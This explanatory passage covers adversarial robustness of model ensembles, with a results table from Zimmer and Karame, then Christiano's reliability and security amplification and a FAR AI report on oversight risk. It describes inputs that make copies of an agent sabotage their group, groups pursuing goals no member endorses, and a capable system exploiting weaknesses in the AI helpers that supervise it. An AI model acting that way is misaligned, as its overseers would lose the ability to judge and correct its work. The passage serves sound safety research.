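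Zimmer and Karame tested private ensembles of up to seven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, averaging the models' logits. They trained some ensembles on the full dataset with different random starting points, and others by splitting the dataset so that no two models shared an image. They attacked the ensembles with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a transfer attack (the common weakness attack on ten surrogates with various architectures) and a query attack (Square Attack with 500 queries). They also searched for training settings, such as the learning rate, that would make the ensembles resist both attacks.

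In the table, the attack columns give the percentage of images whose label the attack failed to change.

| Defence | Settings | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Default | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Seven, same data | Default | 96 | 0 | 40 |
| Three, separate data | Default | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| Five, separate data | Default | 89 | 45 | 45 |
| Seven, separate data | Default | 86 | 63 | 41 |
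| One network | Tuned | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven, same data | Tuned | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five, separate data | Tuned | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Combining seven networks trained on the same data gave no protection against transfer, as expected from the argument about shared weaknesses. When the networks were trained on separate data, they kept 63% of their labels under attack, but their accuracy on clean inputs was nine points lower than that of one ordinary network.

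Zimmer and Karame credit the diversity among the models. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because each of the seven models also trains on only a seventh of the images. A network trained on so little data may differ enough from the attacker's surrogates to resist them without a vote. Testing a single network trained on a seventh of the data would settle this, but the published results don't include that test. They do show that a single network can gain a lot by itself. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised one network's resistance to transfer from 0% to 48%, and voting among seven such networks trained on the same data added only four points, for a total of 52%.

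The choice of surrogates also gave the defender an advantage. All ten were trained with default settings, so a defence that used unusual settings or data resembled them less. An attacker who guessed how the defender trained could train surrogates the same way.

Zimmer and Karame's theoretical explanation is weaker than their data. They argue that a rougher victim resists transfer better, which is the opposite of what *TRS* recommends. In their upper bound, however, a rougher victim has a larger $\sigma_m$, which shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. Roughness could lower the bound only by making the victim's gradients less similar to the surrogates', and that term has a small effect. Their experiments still show, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that training with lower learning rates makes a victim more resistant to transfer attacks but more vulnerable to query attacks, although the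 ImageNet test used only single networks.

### The case for aggregation

The best argument for a defensive ensemble is that some images clearly fool one model but not most of the others, which can be true even if the models don't fail independently. Averaging seven networks raised resistance to the query attack from 26% to 40% without lowering clean accuracy, and it raised the resistance of tuned networks by 16 points. He and colleagues' combinations also took more distortion to fool than an undefended model in every test. That has some value when an attacker must keep the distortion small to stop people from noticing it.

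Instead of taking a majority vote, a defender can also require all the models to agree and flag any input on which they don't. An attacker without the weights then has to fool every model on the first attempt, and a failed attempt may raise an alarm. A bank that can send disputed cheques to a clerk might accept wrongly blocking a few percent of honest ones. Even imperfect diversity among the models would help, provided the attacker couldn't test images in advance.

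The most promising members for such a panel are models that the attacker can't easily imitate and that are robust on their own. Organisations that each hold private data already have models that are hard to imitate. Adversarially trained models would be much more robust individually than the fragile models in most of these studies. In Zimmer and Karame's comparison, though, a single adversarially trained network withstood both attacks better than every ensemble, with about the same clean accuracy as the most transfer-resistant ensembles. Adversarial training is probably the better choice for a defender who can use only one measure, though it took up to 40 GPU hours per model in that comparison.

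### Copies of one agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, faced the same problem when designing groups of AI systems. His proposal, iterated amplification, builds a capable system out of many calls to a weaker one that people trust. More calls mean more chances for one to go wrong, so he wanted a way to make a group safer than its members.

*Universality and security amplification* separates two problems, using copies of Christiano, its author, as the example. One copy in a million might misbehave on a given day by chance. Reliability amplification means combining copies so that the group misbehaves much less often. Christiano thinks this is probably possible because two copies will rarely go wrong at once. A plain majority vote isn't enough when there are many acceptable answers, so in his version three copies discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and they vote on the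 proposals.

The other problem is an input that consistently makes a copy misbehave, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Christiano calls this an attack. If ten copies see the argument, all ten misbehave, and voting can't correct the failure because it only removes failures that arise inside individual members. In the notation above, reliability amplification works when $\theta(x)$ is small for every input and fails when some input has a $\theta(x)$ near 1.

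"Security amplification" is his attempt at the harder problem. The group breaks a question into simpler pieces, so no member sees anything as complex as the original. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one member. Suppose the group can break every question at least that complex into pieces below $k_A$, and the members handle those pieces safely. Then an attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on an individual. Building groups out of groups might raise the threshold each time.

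Christiano defines complexity through a random process that generates questions. If it produces question $Q$ with probability $\mu(Q)$, the complexity is

$$k(Q)=-\log\mu(Q),$$

so a question is complex if one would have to draw many samples before seeing it. Half of the time, the process generates a question and then picks one of the $N$ pieces into which the group would divide it. A piece $Q'$ that could have come from many questions $Q_i$ therefore has a probability of at least

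$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

The piece is simpler than the original if the original accounts for less than $1/2N$ of that sum. With 16 pieces, the limit is 1/32, so each piece must leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. "When did this happen?" passes easily because it could be part of a great many questions. Christiano expects to find a better definition.

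He also estimates how simple the pieces must be. Ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and with some deliberate searching they could in effect check around 100 million random questions for attacks. He would feel safe relying on $10^8$ questions and unsafe with $10^{30}$. He doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

The scheme loses abilities that can't be split among the group's members. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate badly, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano also acknowledges that the group may behave badly even if each member behaves well. One member could work out what the user wants and another could work out which action best achieves it, and together they would pursue a goal in a way that no member would have endorsed.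 He later added that meta-execution, his specific procedure for dividing questions, can't work by itself.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, examines the risk when systems that help train or supervise a more capable one have adversarial weaknesses. It rates imitation-based iterated amplification as medium risk because the main system would be highly able to exploit its helpers but would have little incentive to do so. It rates scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge another system's work, as high risk because the incentive is strong. The ratings are subjective, and none of the approaches it rates is free of risk.
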